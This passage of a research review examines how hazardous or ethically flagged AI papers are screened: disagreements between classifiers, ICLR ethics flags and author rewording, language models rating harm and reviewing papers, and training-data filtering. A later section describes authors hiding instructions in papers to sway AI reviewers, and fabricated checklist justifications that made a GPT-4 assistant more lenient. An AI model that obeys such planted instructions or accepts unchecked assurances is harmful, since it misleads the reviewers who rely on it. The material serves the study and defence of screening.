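The two screens largely agree about ethics but not about safety. Silva and Oduro's first stage flagged 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety papers. That figure is the first stage's recall on those papers if Roytburg and Miller's labels are correct, or the precision of Roytburg and Miller's safety label if Silva and Oduro's are correct.

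Much of the gap comes from Silva and Oduro's deliberate choice to define safety as work on highly capable systems and the risks of misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put the robustness of narrow models, such as image classifiers, in a separate reliability class, while Roytburg and Miller count robustness as safety. Counting the reliability papers as safety would raise the match from 27% to 58%.

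That still leaves about 600 papers that one team counted as safety and the other team's model classified as general machine learning. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. If so, Gemini included far more irrelevant papers than its agreement with the two human checkers suggests. If not, DeepSeek missed hundreds of safety papers. Someone could find out by reading 100 of the 600 papers, chosen at random.

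The comparison also covers only papers that Roytburg and Miller had selected. By the published percentages, about 680 of them are among the 3,172 that Silva and Oduro's first stage classed as safety. Some of the other 2,500 come from the 2025 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, which the earlier study didn't cover, and others may be in Roytburg and Miller's set under slightly different titles. The rest are worth checking for papers that the keyword filter missed.

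A broad definition of AI safety can leave out papers that a narrower one includes. ETO counts work on unwanted bias as safety, while Silva and Oduro normally class it as ethics. Articles on public policy are less likely to meet ETO's definition, but Silva and Oduro have a safety category for policy and governance. Under the RAFT definition, either kind of paper would count only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it. Each screen can therefore have good recall by its own definition and still miss many papers that another was built to find.

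### The rarest categories

The counts are least reliable for the subjects closest to hazardous research.

| Main subject of the paper | Three-conference count, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
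| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Suppose Silva and Oduro's ten venues had published four papers mainly about biorisk and the screen had found one. Recall in that category would be 25%, but if the screen had made no other mistakes, its recall for safety papers as a whole would still be 99.9%. Missing three interpretability papers instead would not noticeably change recall for either interpretability papers or safety papers as a whole.

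The validation was unlikely to detect this kind of problem. The second-stage sample had 100 random papers from the safety class, apart from those about race. It had about a 29% chance of including any of the 11 papers on dangerous capabilities, and a 3% chance of including the biorisk paper.

The biorisk counts of one and three are too small to show a real difference. The gap between 11 and 55 is too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that one screen missed 44 papers. The studies cover different venues, and 43% of the safety papers in the three-conference count are from 2026, by which time research on dangerous capabilities may have grown.

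Silva and Oduro also have two categories that the three-conference count lacks, evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and auditing (13 papers). Without these, a model might well have put a paper that tests for harmful behaviour under dangerous capabilities.

Both tables count each paper under one main subject. A study of whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen might be counted under biorisk, dangerous capabilities or red-teaming, so a biorisk count of one doesn't mean only one paper dealt with biological risk. Both studies also leave out workshops, preprints and company reports. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* says that a large part of safety research appears there, and warns against reading its count as a survey of the whole field.

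### Whose harms count as safety

Silva and Oduro adopted a narrow definition of safety to criticise it. They took the definition from research agendas and from the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, which commit a company to act when a model crosses certain thresholds. Most of these frameworks have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination.

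Their argument draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety inherits this view and classifies harms by who gets hurt rather than by severity, so the field calls some harms "catastrophes" but calls harms to Black people "bias".

In support, they report that only 11% of the safety papers' abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers' abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe racial harm using safety vocabulary.

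The hardest cases for the narrow definition are papers about harm done by safety measures. Several studies found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. If a screen built on the narrow definition classed such a paper as ethics, its designers would count that as correct. Under ETO's definition, which includes unwanted bias, leaving the paper out would be a miss. Silva and Oduro would say that the narrow definition is at fault, and that validating the screen against labels based on it could not reveal the error.

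Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the result is partly circular, because the prompt told the model to class social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. They offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels. One of them, how rarely safety papers mention race, isn't fully independent, because the prompt had already kept most papers on racial bias out of the safety class. The other two are stronger. The model recorded the vocabulary of each abstract separately from its class, and 55% of the race-focused papers appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of the corpus.

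Someone who prefers the narrow definition could accept all these numbers and reply that they reflect a division of labour. The same study confirmed 4,226 ethics papers, almost twice as many as safety papers, so researchers have hardly ignored present-day harms. Silva and Oduro answer that the label has consequences, because company frameworks and the tests built around them follow what counts as safety. This is a reasonable concern about policy. They also claim that the boundary goes back to the field's intellectual roots in eugenics, but a count of abstracts can't settle that historical question.

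Other critics think that such counts include too many papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes the lack of a score for relevance to existential risk as a shortcoming of its data, and says that language models judge this relevance poorly. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* suggests that most of the nearly 4,000 papers in its database probably do little to prevent a catastrophe. These critics might count a paper that Silva and Oduro would want to add as a false positive.

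Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels, which would let readers redraw the boundaries between safety, ethics and reliability and recount the papers. Some papers on racial harm would still be missing, because the second stage checked for race only in papers that the first stage had classed as safety or ethics. The model also missed abstracts that referred to Black people indirectly, for example as "dark-skinned patients".

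## Ethics flags at ICLR and what authors change afterwards

Most of the screens described so far rely on what authors write about their work, which authors can rewrite. The best evidence on how they do so comes from human peer review. Reviewers at the leading machine-learning conferences can flag a submission for ethical problems, and one of these conferences, ICLR, publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to compare flagged papers with the versions released after rejection or withdrawal. In 83% of the cases traced, the authors had not changed the methods or procedures that raised the concern, including 34% in which they had mainly changed the wording.

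The flags cover ethical problems of every kind, from plagiarism to surveillance, so these figures do not measure how well reviewers find hazardous research.

### How a reviewer flags a paper

Under the ICLR 2026 guide, reviewers submit a short report with each review, stating whether the paper may violate the conference's Code of Ethics and, if so, why. The area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews, then works with the program chairs and an ethics board to resolve any flagged case. The code consists of general principles and isn't meant to be prescriptive, so reviewers have to judge for themselves what counts as a violation.

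On the 2026 ICML form, a reviewer who flags a paper also explains the concern and picks the kind of expert who should look at it. NeurIPS (2026) sends flagged papers to ethics reviewers, who assess the risks and suggest ways to reduce them, but the ordinary committee still decides whether to accept the paper and rarely rejects one on ethical grounds. Bengio, Raji and colleagues, in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, report that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions that year. The chairs rejected one for ethical reasons and accepted eight on condition that the authors made changes.

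A flag doesn't guarantee that an ethics expert will read the paper. In 2023, the ICLR program chairs sorted through 190 flagged papers themselves and gave priority to those with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. The ethics committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail. A flagged paper that was likely to be rejected could easily have had no expert review.

Conferences have since grown much larger. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 submissions, of which Nishi and colleagues count 1,100 as flagged, or about 5.6%. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML had 24,661 submissions and 56 ethics reviewers. If ICML reviewers flagged papers at the same rate, each ethics reviewer would have had about 25 papers, even with only one ethics review per paper. NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers to take no more than five papers each.

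### What the flags are about

NeurIPS has published counts by category. A paper can appear in more than one.

| Concern | Flagged papers, 2021 | Flagged main-track papers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 91 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms | 22 | 83 |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 76 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 63 |
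| Responsible research practice, such as ethics-board approval | 30 | 61 |
| Breach of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics | not offered | 53 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 39 |
| All flagged papers | 265 | 395 |

The 2023 figures come from NeurIPS's own review of that year's process. In both years, about a fifth of the flagged papers were in the "inappropriate applications and impact" category, which is the closest to dual-use research. Even that category is mostly described in terms of human rights, so it could include a paper on police profiling as well as one on cyberattacks.

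Reviewers can also flag hazardous papers for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues' list of common problems in 2021 includes models that could produce fake content for misinformation campaigns, and attacks on working systems published without properly warning the affected organisation. But no category specifically covers research that could help someone cause large-scale harm, so we can't tell from the counts how many such papers reviewers flagged.

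### When only one reviewer objects

ICLR aimed to assign four reviewers to each paper in 2026. If each reviewer independently had a 25% chance (an invented figure) of flagging a paper that deserves a flag, the chance that nobody flags it would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

Real papers differ in how obvious their problems are, so more of them pass unflagged. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 45% chance of flagging any paper in the more obvious half and a 5% chance of flagging any paper in the other half. The average is still 25%, but the share that passes unflagged rises to (0.55⁴ + 0.95⁴)/2, or about 45%, and most of those are the less obvious cases.

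Evidence from NeurIPS suggests that even a 25% chance of each reviewer flagging a paper is too optimistic. In the example with equal chances, 62% of the flagged papers would have a flag from only one reviewer. At NeurIPS in 2021, 97% did. If four reviewers judge independently and the papers are all alike, a share that high implies that each reviewer had about a 2% chance of flagging a paper, and that about 92% of such papers would pass unflagged.

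Many of the flags were wrong, though, and two reviewers would rarely flag the same paper by mistake. When two ethics reviewers examined a flagged paper, both reported no ethical issue in about 35% of cases. Removing that share of flagged papers, all with a single flag, lowers the estimate only from 92% to 88%. The estimate is still crude because the papers differed and the number of reviewers varied.

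NeurIPS gave 882 of the 2021 submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The second committee therefore didn't flag 20 of the 23 papers flagged by the first, even though the text was the same. Any study of what happens to flags after a paper is rewritten has to allow for this disagreement between committees.

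The organisers knew that reviewers were failing to flag some papers. Late in the 2021 process, they searched the submissions for deprecated datasets and for work on surveillance or biometric data, and found papers that should have had flags. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar keyword search the following year. Such searches are a sensible backup, but they find only the kinds of problem that organisers already know to look for.

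### Tracing papers after rejection

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews, and found 2,498 papers with an ethics flag. Their 2021 data contained no public flags. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected.

Later versions of these papers were difficult to find because authors often change the title, abstract or list of co-authors. The team searched OpenAlex using variants of the title, authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They ranked the 6,618 candidates by similarity, cut them to 601, then read each pair and kept the 446 that were clearly the same project.

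For each pair, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and assigned the pair to one of five categories. Methods included data, models and experiments, while procedures included consent, oversight and how the authors released their work.

| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None observed | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
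| Methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In the 153 papers with mainly new wording, the authors changed their claims, their account of limitations or their discussion of harms. The last three categories total 76 papers, or 17%. Some of these authors added safety evaluations or removed information that identified people, and others obtained ethics-board approval or restricted access to their data.

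Some of these 76 papers may be as hazardous as before. Approval from an ethics board protects the people being studied, but it doesn't make a surveillance method less useful to a police state. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) recommends replacing a harmful application when it is incidental to the paper's contribution. Its extreme example is testing a method on classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity, while still noting the possible misuse. Nishi and colleagues would presumably count this as a change of methods, because the data are different. The substitution avoids publishing a ready-made ethnicity classifier, but someone could still train the same method on photographs of faces.

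### What the authors said

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers, because comparing two versions of a paper doesn't show why its authors changed something. They chose the papers for variety. Eleven seemed to involve a change in the research, eight did not, and in six the relevant practice apparently predated the flag. Only four of the 25 were about harmful applications.

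In most of these histories, only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. Authors often replied at length and conceded part of the criticism while the reviewers could still change their scores. Some of those concessions were missing from the later version, which the original reviewers would not be judging. ICLR lets authors submit a rejected paper elsewhere, "modified or not". The old reviews stay online, but the next reviewers may never see them, so Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially.

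Three of the 25 invited researchers agreed to an interview. One described the resubmitted papers as "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. The third had cut the part that reviewers focused on and rewritten the introduction for computer scientists, but had also recruited 5,000 people to label more data. This researcher accepted several criticisms as fair and saw the main one as a matter of presentation.

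Three interviews are too few to show how common any of these responses is, but the second researcher's account is a useful example of what an automated screen might have to handle. A program that read only the title and abstract would get a substantially different description of the same research.

### How far the 17% can be trusted

Nishi and colleagues found later versions of 446 of the 1,857 papers, or 24%. Some of the other 1,411 may have no later version because their authors abandoned the project after the flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. The team acknowledges that it can't see these cases. The share of all 1,857 projects that were changed or dropped would be 4% if none of the 1,411 were, and 80% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 17% applies only to projects that reappeared and that the team could recognise.

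Many of the missing papers may not have reappeared yet, since 1,100 of the 2,498 flagged papers were from 2026. The search also favoured later versions with similar titles and abstracts, so it would tend to miss projects whose authors had changed the research a great deal, as well as projects whose authors had kept the research but thoroughly rewritten the description. The study may therefore undercount the second group, which matters most for an automated screen.

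Some of the original flags were probably wrong, and those papers' authors had no reason to change their methods. If 35% of the 446 flags were unfounded, as the NeurIPS ethics reviews suggest, and none of those papers had changed, excluding them would raise the share with a real change from 17% to about 26%, so most authors would still have kept their methods.

The reviewer may also have wanted only a change of wording. At NeurIPS in 2021, ethics reviewers often recommended only that authors discuss a problem in the paper. An author who did so would count here as making a mainly rhetorical change, despite having done everything the reviewer asked.

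The labels involve judgment. Four researchers assigned them and met regularly to compare decisions, but they don't report how often they agreed. The study covers only ICLR. Nishi and colleagues expect the same patterns at NeurIPS and ICML because the review process is similar, though they accept that the rates may differ.

### Clarifying and misleading

Rewording can make a paper more honest. Nishi and colleagues credit authors for narrowing their claims, explaining limitations and documenting their data sources. They object only to treating such revisions as changes to the research.

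Suppose a paper describes a system that identifies protesters in drone footage. After a flag, the authors might add that it works only at short range and in good light. If this is true, it helps readers judge the danger. Alternatively, the authors might describe the system as "crowd analytics for event safety" and stop mentioning protesters, so readers would understand less about what it can do. Both revisions leave the system unchanged and would count as mainly rhetorical. Nishi and colleagues did not try to separate the two kinds, so their 153 cases are not evidence that the authors were trying to hide anything.

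Authors can also mislead readers without meaning to. Scott (2026), in *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, uses "sidepromising" to mean presenting harmful technology in terms of hypothetical benefits. One example is justifying robotics research by its use in search and rescue when the same search methods may also work for surveillance or for finding targets to attack. The authors may sincerely hope that rescuers will use their work.

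Human reviewers also have trouble judging more than a paper's own description of the work. One reviewer interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) said that reviewers can't determine whether researchers acted ethically, only whether the paper addresses the ethical issues. Requiring authors to write more about ethics may not help. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the computer-security community. Several warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, such as having a language model write the ethics section. A screen might then mistake such a section for evidence of careful reflection.

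### Would an automated screen lose the paper?

A screen that relies on how a paper describes its work could flag the first version and miss a reworded one with the same methods. This is an inference, because Nishi and colleagues did not run a classifier or a language model on the two versions.

Adding a frank discussion of misuse could make a paper more likely to be flagged, because it adds hazardous terms for the screen to detect. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found no discussion of ethics in 41 of 80 papers on the security of language technology, even though some of them introduced attacks that criminals could use. A screen that looks for stated risks would tend to flag the more candid papers. ICML tells its reviewers to reward authors for being open about potential harms, but such a screen would penalize them for it.

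The 446 pairs would make a good test of which effect is stronger:

1. Experts read the methods in both versions, without the title, abstract or introduction, and decide whether the research deserves a flag. The tester keeps the pairs in which both versions do.
2. The screen scores each version separately, several times, with the same instructions and the same threshold.
3. The tester counts how many papers lose their flag in the later version and how many gain one.
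4. The tester does the same for the pairs in which Nishi and colleagues saw no relevant change. Flags that come and go in this group reflect unrelated edits and random variation in the screen.

Here is an invented result for the 153 reworded papers, assuming for simplicity that all of them deserve a flag.

| | Later version flagged | Later version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version flagged | 60 | 20 |
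| Earlier version not flagged | 8 | 65 |

Recall falls from 52% (80/153) to 44% (68/153). The evidence about the direction of the effect comes from the 28 papers whose result changed, of which 20 lost a flag and 8 gained one. If losing and gaining a flag were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence that the later versions were harder to catch, if the comparison group didn't show the same pattern.

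The test would be much weaker for hazardous research. If a fifth of the 153 papers were flagged for harmful applications, as at NeurIPS, that would be about 30 papers. At the same rates, about four would lose their flag and two would gain one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A tester could get around this by writing new versions of papers that experts already consider hazardous. Each version would keep the original methods section word for word but change the title, abstract and introduction to present the work as defensive, commercial or purely theoretical. Any consistent difference in the scores would then come from the framing. These versions might be more artificial than real revisions, so the tester could use the 153 real ones as a guide. Running the screen on the methods section alone would also show whether it can detect the hazard without the authors' description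 of their aims.

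## Language models as judges of research

Rewording a paper can help it past an automated screen only if the wording affects the model's verdict. Several studies have tested language models as judges of research, and two also tried to sway the models. Only one study, which had models rate how much harm research could do, bears directly on hazard triage. The others had models choose between AI safety proposals, check papers against a conference's standards or review them for quality, so their results apply to hazardous papers only by analogy.

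### Rating harm

Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, had three models from 2025 rate 153 research proposals. Each proposal described a harmful use of the methods, tools or data in one of 51 papers on language processing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok-3 and Google's Gemini-2.5-pro scored every proposal from 1 to 5 on three dimensions:

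- Harmfulness covers how severe and widespread the harm would be, how clear the target is and whether existing protections would stop it.
- Feasibility of misuse covers how easily someone could get the tools and data, and how much skill, time, money and computing power the plan would take.
- Technical soundness covers whether the plan is complete and consistent.

The overall score is the average of the three. The evaluators' average scores compare as follows.

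| | GPT-4.1 | Grok-3 | Gemini-2.5-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | similar | similar | similar |
| Feasibility | higher | higher | lower |
| Soundness | higher | lower | lower |
| Overall | highest | middle | lowest |

The models agreed on harmfulness, but every proposal described something harmful, and three models that gave everything a 5 would also agree. The test would need harmless proposals to show whether a model can separate hazardous papers from harmless ones, as a screen must.

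The disagreement on feasibility and soundness could easily change which papers a screen flags. One of GPT-4.1's proposals scored 5 for harmfulness and 4 for each of the other two dimensions, an average of 4.33, so a screen with a cut-off of 4 would flag it. If a stricter evaluator gave the same harmfulness score but 3 for both feasibility and soundness, the average would be 3.67 and the screen would not flag it.

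For triage, the order in which a model ranks papers matters more than the level of its scores, because an operator with time to read 50 papers will read the top 50 whatever their scores. An operator could correct for Gemini's lower scores by lowering the cut-off if that were the only difference. The same correction might work for the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS on the bioRxiv papers. But Gemini's scores also varied more than the other models' scores, and averages don't show whether the models ranked the proposals in the same order.

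Soundness is also an odd part of a hazard score. One criterion for soundness is a section on risks with specific mitigations, so a proposal could get a higher overall score for explaining how to limit the harm.

Hashemi and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet reliably judge dual-use risk and that human evaluation is essential. The evaluators disagree about feasibility and soundness, so they can't all be right, but one of them might still match experts well. Testing that would require expert ratings of the same proposals. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the scores can't be checked against outcomes either. Newer models might also agree with one another more.

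### Hazards the paper doesn't mention

The 51 papers cover text generation, interpretability, models that handle images as well as text, information retrieval, and ethics and fairness. All three models found harmful uses for work in every area, including fairness.

One of the papers introduces SAGED, a tool for measuring bias in language models so that developers can reduce it. GPT-4.1 proposed looking for biases that existing tests overlook and exploiting them to manipulate people covertly. The paper accurately describes a safety tool. Its authors have not hidden anything, because the harmful use depends on what somebody else decides to do with the tool.

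Any screen that looks for stated hazards can miss a dual-use paper that states none. A keyword filter would find no dangerous terms in it, and a language model asked whether the paper describes a harmful capability could correctly answer no.

A model asked whether anyone could misuse a paper might flag almost every paper. Hashemi and colleagues chose papers for their dual-use potential, so their results don't show how often models would find a harmful use for an ordinary paper. Running the same evaluation on randomly chosen papers would help show this. If the models came up with equally plausible misuses for those, a model's ability to imagine a misuse wouldn't help sort papers.

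A more useful question is how much a paper adds to what a misuser could already do. Other public resources, such as CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, already measure bias in language models, so withholding SAGED would probably have made little difference. A paper that released the first tool of its kind could matter much more, even if its abstract sounded just as harmless. To tell these cases apart, a model needs to know what else is available, which the paper may not mention.

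The 2024 US biology policy covered results that someone could misapply with little or no modification. Many unflagged papers of this kind would be correct negatives by that standard, because someone would have to repurpose their tools and develop them further to misuse them.

### Agreement with safety researchers

No comparable study has set models' hazard ratings of AI papers against those of experts. The nearest evidence is about a different quality, the value of a proposal for AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers. They built the test in four steps:

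1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and recorded how confident they were.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. It allowed each proposal to appear in no more than ten pairs.

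This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time.

The 77% figure comes from cases that the team had selected for being clear. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among strongly confident judgments, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further.

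In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other while the models could not. One author replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage". Another reader noted that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, so the result is weak evidence about how models compare with an expert who studies a proposal carefully.

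Fable 5 may not have done better than chance. Its 60% score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the team tested 19 models. One model guessing at random would get at least 55 of 92 pairs right about 4% of the time, but the best of 19 independent guessers would do so about half the time. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence that the result was more than luck.

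Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, fewer than expected from guessing. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models seem to have favoured the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. When the team removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

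Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The team reduced this effect by averaging over both orders, but an operator who ran each comparison only once could not.

The models' general ability did not predict their scores well. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score, about 41%, was also within the range expected from guessing.

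### What 60% would mean for a screen

Suppose a screen gives a random hazardous paper a higher score than a random harmless one in a share A of cases. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, and experts read everything that scores above the top tenth of harmless papers, then:

recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(A) − 1.28)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A tenth of the distribution lies above 1.28.

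| Pairs ranked correctly (A) | Recall |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 18% |
| 77% | 41% |
| 95% | 85% |

The screen would miss more than four in five hazardous papers at 60%, and still more than half at 77%, the researchers' level.

These illustrations do not forecast how well hazard screens would perform. A model should find many hazardous papers easier to rank than safety proposals, because a paper on a stronger cyberattack differs far more from one on image compression than two safety proposals differ from each other. Borderline papers would be harder to rank, and the test excluded most close calls.

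The researchers' discussions are a useful guide to making reference labels for hazards. Baig and colleagues used the transcripts to classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, a researcher didn't know the relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix mistakes like these. But 23% of the disagreements were about facts nobody could check yet, such as how well a technique would work on future systems, and 21% were about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. Experts judging hazards would face both problems, because they have to predict whether a misuse would work and decide how much risk is acceptable.

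Having experts discuss their labels in pairs would be worthwhile. If testers then drop every paper on which the experts remain unsure, the screen will seem to have higher recall than it will have on real submissions. Testers could instead keep the unclear papers and report recall on them separately.

### Assurances that nobody has checked

A 2024 experiment at NeurIPS revealed a more basic weakness. NeurIPS authors complete a 15-question checklist and justify each answer. Three of the questions come close to hazard screening: whether the work follows the code of ethics, whether the paper discusses harmful effects on society, and whether the authors have safeguards for releasing data or models that someone could misuse.

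In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered authors a GPT-4 assistant. For each checklist question, the model read the paper, the author's answer and the justification, then wrote comments and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Authors submitted 234 papers voluntarily, and only they saw the results. Over 70% of those who answered a later survey found the assistant useful. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 said it was too strict.

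The team also tested whether an author could manipulate the assistant. Justifications rewritten by another AI system, including fabricated ones, raised the scores and made the assistant significantly more lenient. The assistant had the paper and could have checked the justifications against it, but unsupported claims still helped.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result shows a kind of failure but not how often current models fail this way. The result also concerns compliance with a checklist, though a hazard screen would encounter similar assurances, such as a claim that the authors had removed dangerous details or given the code only to trusted researchers. Either claim could be a good reason to clear a paper if it were true.

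Honest authors also adapt to a checker. In 40 cases, authors used the assistant twice, and they tended to write much longer justifications the second time. Some may have added useful information. But authors who see a screen's reasons also learn which parts of the text to change. Those who reworded their flagged ICLR papers learned this from human reviewers.

The assistant also read only the first 15,000 words of very long papers and didn't follow external links, so if used to screen for hazards, it could miss a dangerous detail in a late appendix or a code repository. Current models can read much longer documents, though an operator may still cut the text to save money.

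### Models as reviewers in 2026

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, and compared their ratings with those of the human reviewers on ten-point scales.

Most models gave higher ratings than human reviewers, especially to weaker papers. The clearest case was Llama-3.3-70B, which rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher on average, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 rated papers about half a point lower than the human reviewers did at both ICLR conferences. On the ICLR 2025 papers, switching between these two models would change the average rating by more than two points. Most models, including some that gave lower ratings, also reported more confidence than the human reviewers, so a model's stated confidence is a poor reason to skip a human check.

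Nearly all the models also devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than people did, and several devoted a larger share to reproducibility. The study grouped ethical and social concerns with various other criteria under "Others", so it can't show whether models flag misuse as often as people do.

An older result may be more relevant. Ye and colleagues (2024), cited by Li, Xiong and colleagues, found that models were 4.5 times as likely as human reviewers to repeat limitations that authors had already disclosed instead of raising new ones. If models treat risks in the same way, a screen will catch only the dangers that authors disclose. Nobody has tested this on hazardous papers, but an easy test would be to delete the discussion of risks from each paper and score the rest again.

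### Instructions hidden in a paper

Some authors have gone beyond favourable wording and hidden instructions for an AI reviewer in their papers, where human readers won't notice them. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested this by having the models review each paper with and without a hidden instruction. They counted how many papers rose from below 8 out of 10 to 8 or above when the instruction was added. A substantial fraction did, although the effect varied sharply between model families. In earlier work that they cite, hidden instructions pushed acceptance scores close to 100% in the most susceptible models.

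Those attacks were designed to get good reviews rather than low hazard scores, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hazard screening. The weakness probably does, because a hazard screen also reads text written by the people whose work it judges, and authors who want to avoid a flag have a similar motive to manipulate it.

Hidden instructions could also interfere with ethics flags from human reviewers. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey in which more than half of the researchers said they used AI tools in peer review. A reviewer who relies on a model's summary may miss a concern that the model left out.

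ICLR now treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. This discourages authors from including them, but the rule can be enforced only if someone finds the instructions. A preprint server could help by comparing the text its software extracts from each paper with the text visible on the page, and sending the paper to a human if the two differ. It could also give the model images of the pages instead of the extracted text. This would keep out invisible instructions, but not ones in very small print.

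Neither measure would stop a false assurance stated openly in the paper. To prevent this, the screen could score the methods before it reads the authors' account of their safeguards, and lower the score for an assurance only after a person has checked it. This would take more staff time and produce more false alarms, but an author could no longer get a hazardous paper through the screen just by writing that it is safe.

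## Filtering hazardous documents out of training data

Some AI developers screen their training documents, including scientific papers, to keep models from learning certain hazardous knowledge. Sharma and colleagues want their bioRxiv screen to contribute to such filters. The usual alternative is to teach an already trained model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around the refusals, and anyone who can download the model can remove them with further training.

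A developer can measure the effect of missed documents by training one model on the filtered documents and another on the unfiltered ones, then asking both the same questions. If the filtered model does no better than guessing, it can't have learned much of what the questions cover from the documents the filter missed.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran an unusually thorough test of filtering hazardous documents out of training data. Companies that filter for safety reveal much less. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, wrote in a shorter summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, that none of these companies had described their methods, how much they removed or precisely what effect it had. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

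### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues targeted background knowledge about viruses and laboratory techniques as a harmless proxy for knowledge that is dangerous in itself. They took this proxy from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that comes with 24,453 papers on the target subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

The filter has two stages:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked technical terms out of 15,231 of the 24,453 papers. After dropping terms that were too common in general biology, the team had a list of 6,178. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks.
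2. A classifier based on ModernBERT, a small language model, read the rest. The team had trained it on 198,184 documents, including papers, papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, and web pages that Llama had labelled. It removed a document if any part scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, a very low cut-off that favours recall.

Training began with a main stage of about 410 million web documents and ended with a shorter stage that included many more scientific papers. About 375 million of the main-stage documents (91.6%) never reached the classifier because they didn't contain enough listed terms.

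The team compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter removed everything the keyword list caught, without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the late stage.

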